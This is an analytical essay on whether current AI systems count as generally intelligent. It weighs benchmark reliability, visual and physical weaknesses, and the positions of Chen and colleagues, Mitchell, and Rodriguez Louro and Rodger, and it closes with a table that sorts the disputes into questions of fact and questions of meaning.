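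GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 percent if it has to succeed only once, 98 percent on a typical try, and 92 percent if it has to succeed every time. Opus 5.5's score drops from 99 percent under the first standard to 63 percent under the last. An estimate of how far a model has come toward human level, given as a percentage, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how reliably the model has to perform.

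Small error rates add up quickly. If a model's mistakes were independent of each other, the chance of getting *n* answers right in a row would be:

chance of no mistakes = (accuracy on one try)^*n*

If its mistakes were randomly distributed, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8 percent accuracy would get all 16 tries at a question right only 70 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4 percent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Consistent mistakes are easier to work around, since users can learn which tasks to avoid. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions it got right only on some tries.

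The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. An agent that performs each of 50 steps correctly 98 percent of the time will complete all 50 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. It can do much better if it notices and corrects its mistakes, which is one reason the second agent helped on the freelance projects.

The figure of 86 percent also depends on the choice of 16 answers. Requiring 160 would lower it, and requiring four would raise it. Kelly and colleagues tested people only once on each original question, so we don't know whether the best models are more or less consistent than people on this exam. If people's mistakes were random slips, a person who got 90.8 percent right on one try would get all 16 right only 21 percent of the time. If people always failed the same groups of questions, that share could be as high as 91 percent.

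On other visual tests, models fail most of the problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, which require looking at many places in turn. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent of the 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5 is older than most of the models in Humanity's First Exam, so a current model might do better.

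The best model's score is 108 percent of the human score for a single try at Humanity's First Exam and 11 percent for the active-vision test. People find both tests easy, so a percentage based on "simple tasks" could vary widely with the choice of tasks.

### Learning on the job and working in unfamiliar places

Current models can learn a great deal within a single session. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 easily led on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games on which GPT-6 Astra usually outperformed the median person.

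Deployed models still have the weakness that earned GPT-5 a zero for memory storage. What they learn from the text they are given doesn't normally change the network itself. Opus 5 can take in up to a million tokens at once, but its built-in knowledge ends in May 2026.

Models also learn less well from examples when they get no feedback on whether they have succeeded. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organization's graphic style and asked for a new graphic. The result was cluttered and hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. A player in a game can see whether a move worked, but a model given only good charts has to work out what they have in common.

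There is much less evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar places. Thompson's countdown lists making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as achieved in 2026. A milestone like this shows that a robot has succeeded, but not how often robots would succeed in a hundred different kitchens. It belongs in the first column of the table above, where even the weakest models score nearly 100 percent. Robots still often fail to untie bows and fold trousers, which suggests that reliability is a serious problem even in familiar places.

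### The case that human-level intelligence already exists

In their Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures don't disqualify AI from being generally intelligent. They conclude that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They judge AI by the standard of an individual human, who can be generally intelligent without being perfect or knowing every field, and they see no reason to demand more of a machine.

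They define general intelligence by breadth (ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those areas). They describe three ascending tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert problem solving and revolutionary discovery. In February 2026 they claimed only that AI had reached the first two. With the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results since then, they have a good case for the third, at least in mathematics.

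Much of their argument is about what intelligence doesn't require. They accept that models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but reply that people have false memories and biases too. They answer the objection that language models have no bodies by noting that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, as Johnson reports. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't.

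They similarly think intelligence depends on what a system can do, not on how it learned to do it. Bergen, one of the four, says language models learned about the world "through processes unlike human learning", but they don't think this matters. They also think companies distort the question by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which no employer could expect of a person.

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared earlier language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that many people regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was general even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. If a system can be general without being reliable, the failures in Humanity's First Exam are weaker evidence against the article's claim than they first appear.

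Failures on easy tasks are more of a problem for the tiers. Among people, success at a higher tier is good evidence of success at the lower ones. An olympiad medalist can almost certainly count mugs. The exam shows that this inference fails for AI, so a model's ability to do easy things has to be tested separately. Chen and colleagues could reply that counting mugs is as inessential as controlling eight arms, and that blind people can't count mugs in a picture either, but their own list of abilities includes practical reasoning, much of which depends on seeing what is there.

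### How to test an alien intelligence

Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out answers with his hoof, but was responding to small movements by the person asking the question.

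Some of the evidence Chen and colleagues use is open to this kind of doubt. In a 2025 Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by conversation, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The test probably measures how human someone seems in a short chat. If a higher score meant more human intelligence, GPT-4.5 would have more of it than humans do.

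Exam results have a similar weakness. When Kelly and colleagues changed a key detail in a well-known riddle, models sometimes still gave the answer to the original. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. So we can't tell from a correct answer to the original riddle alone whether the model reasoned or remembered.

AI can also be a poor judge of other AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with people's verdicts on older AI models. The automated judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 percent, nearly three times the 6.3 percent that human judges gave. A judge that can't use the software properly won't detect that a 3D model is broken if the picture of it looks good.

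Mitchell's criticism is much weaker when applied to the open problems. Nobody knew the answers, so the AI could not have remembered them or picked them up from the questioner, and a computer checked the proofs. These results show that AI can do original mathematics, however strange the process, but not that it can do anything else. Mitchell's methods would help test what else it can do.

Mitchell and Chen's group both think AI works differently from a human mind. Mitchell concludes that a test designed for people may not mean the same thing when a machine takes it, but Chen and colleagues treat the accumulated results much as they would treat a person's. Their disagreement is partly factual, because researchers can check whether a model's score on one task predicts its performance on others.

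### Whether intelligence is social and embodied

*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026), by a linguist and a biologist, argues that comparing human intelligence with a machine's exam results is a category error. Human intelligence, in their view, belongs mainly to groups. Scientists, for example, rely on shared methods, institutions and a language that nobody invented alone. Human thinking also develops from infancy through touch, movement and contact with other people.

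Several of their factual supporting claims are now out of date. They describe AI as "narrow, derivative and dependent on human input", which is hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also say that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate, but on the freelance projects, one agent reviewed another's work and sent it back for revision. This cooperation was limited and involved no friendship or shared moral responsibility, but it improved the results.

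Around 80 percent of online content is in ten languages, while people speak more than 7,000. A model trained on that content may have learned far more about some societies than others, which fits the uneven results that Romero and colleagues got across countries.

The argument about groups raises the question of whether to measure AI against one person or many. The Remote Labor Index in effect uses many, because each project has its own specialist, and an individual human would also fall short by that standard. But models learned from the writing of millions of people, so if human achievements are collective, AI's are too. The argument is a good reason to state which comparison is being made, but it doesn't show that AI falls short of either one person or many people.

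Whether intelligence needs a body is harder to settle. Hawking's great mind went on working after he lost most of his movement, but he had grown up able to walk, handle objects and play with other children, and he could see and hear throughout his life. His example therefore doesn't show that such a mind could develop without a body.

The results for AI are mixed evidence on whether intelligence depends on having a body. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger say that physical experience provides the foundation for abstract reasoning. Language models came to excel at abstract mathematics without that foundation, so it can't be necessary for every kind of abstract reasoning. But AI is weakest at vision and physical skill, as someone who thinks bodies matter would expect, and as LeCun, who ranks cats above current AI in understanding the physical world, would too. A simpler possible explanation is that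 developers have had more useful text to train on than useful recordings of physical action.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Several of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed about what AI can do.

| Question | Type of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models reason through exam questions or remember similar ones? | Fact | New questions, and altered versions of familiar ones |
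| Does success at expert work predict success at easy work? | Fact | Giving the same models both |
| Can abstract reasoning develop without a body? | Fact | AI's mathematical results already suggest that it can |
| Does physical understanding require a body? | Fact | Comparing systems trained with and without physical experience |
| How reliable must a system be to count as able? | Meaning | Stating the required success rate |
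| Should AI be compared with one person or with a society? | Meaning | Naming the group |
| Is a body part of intelligence, or only one way to acquire it? | Meaning | No experiment |

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the Nature comment, criticizes some of its details but argues that the question itself is the bigger problem. It points out that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. An ordinary person can be said to have general intelligence, but "artificial general intelligence" has acquired other meanings, including OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A system could easily have the general intelligence of an ordinary person and still fall short of OpenAI's standard.

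Descriptions of Claude Fable 5.2 differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI, calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Hong found that it didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick and Hong could both be right, even if they agreed about how the model did on every task, because they are applying different standards.
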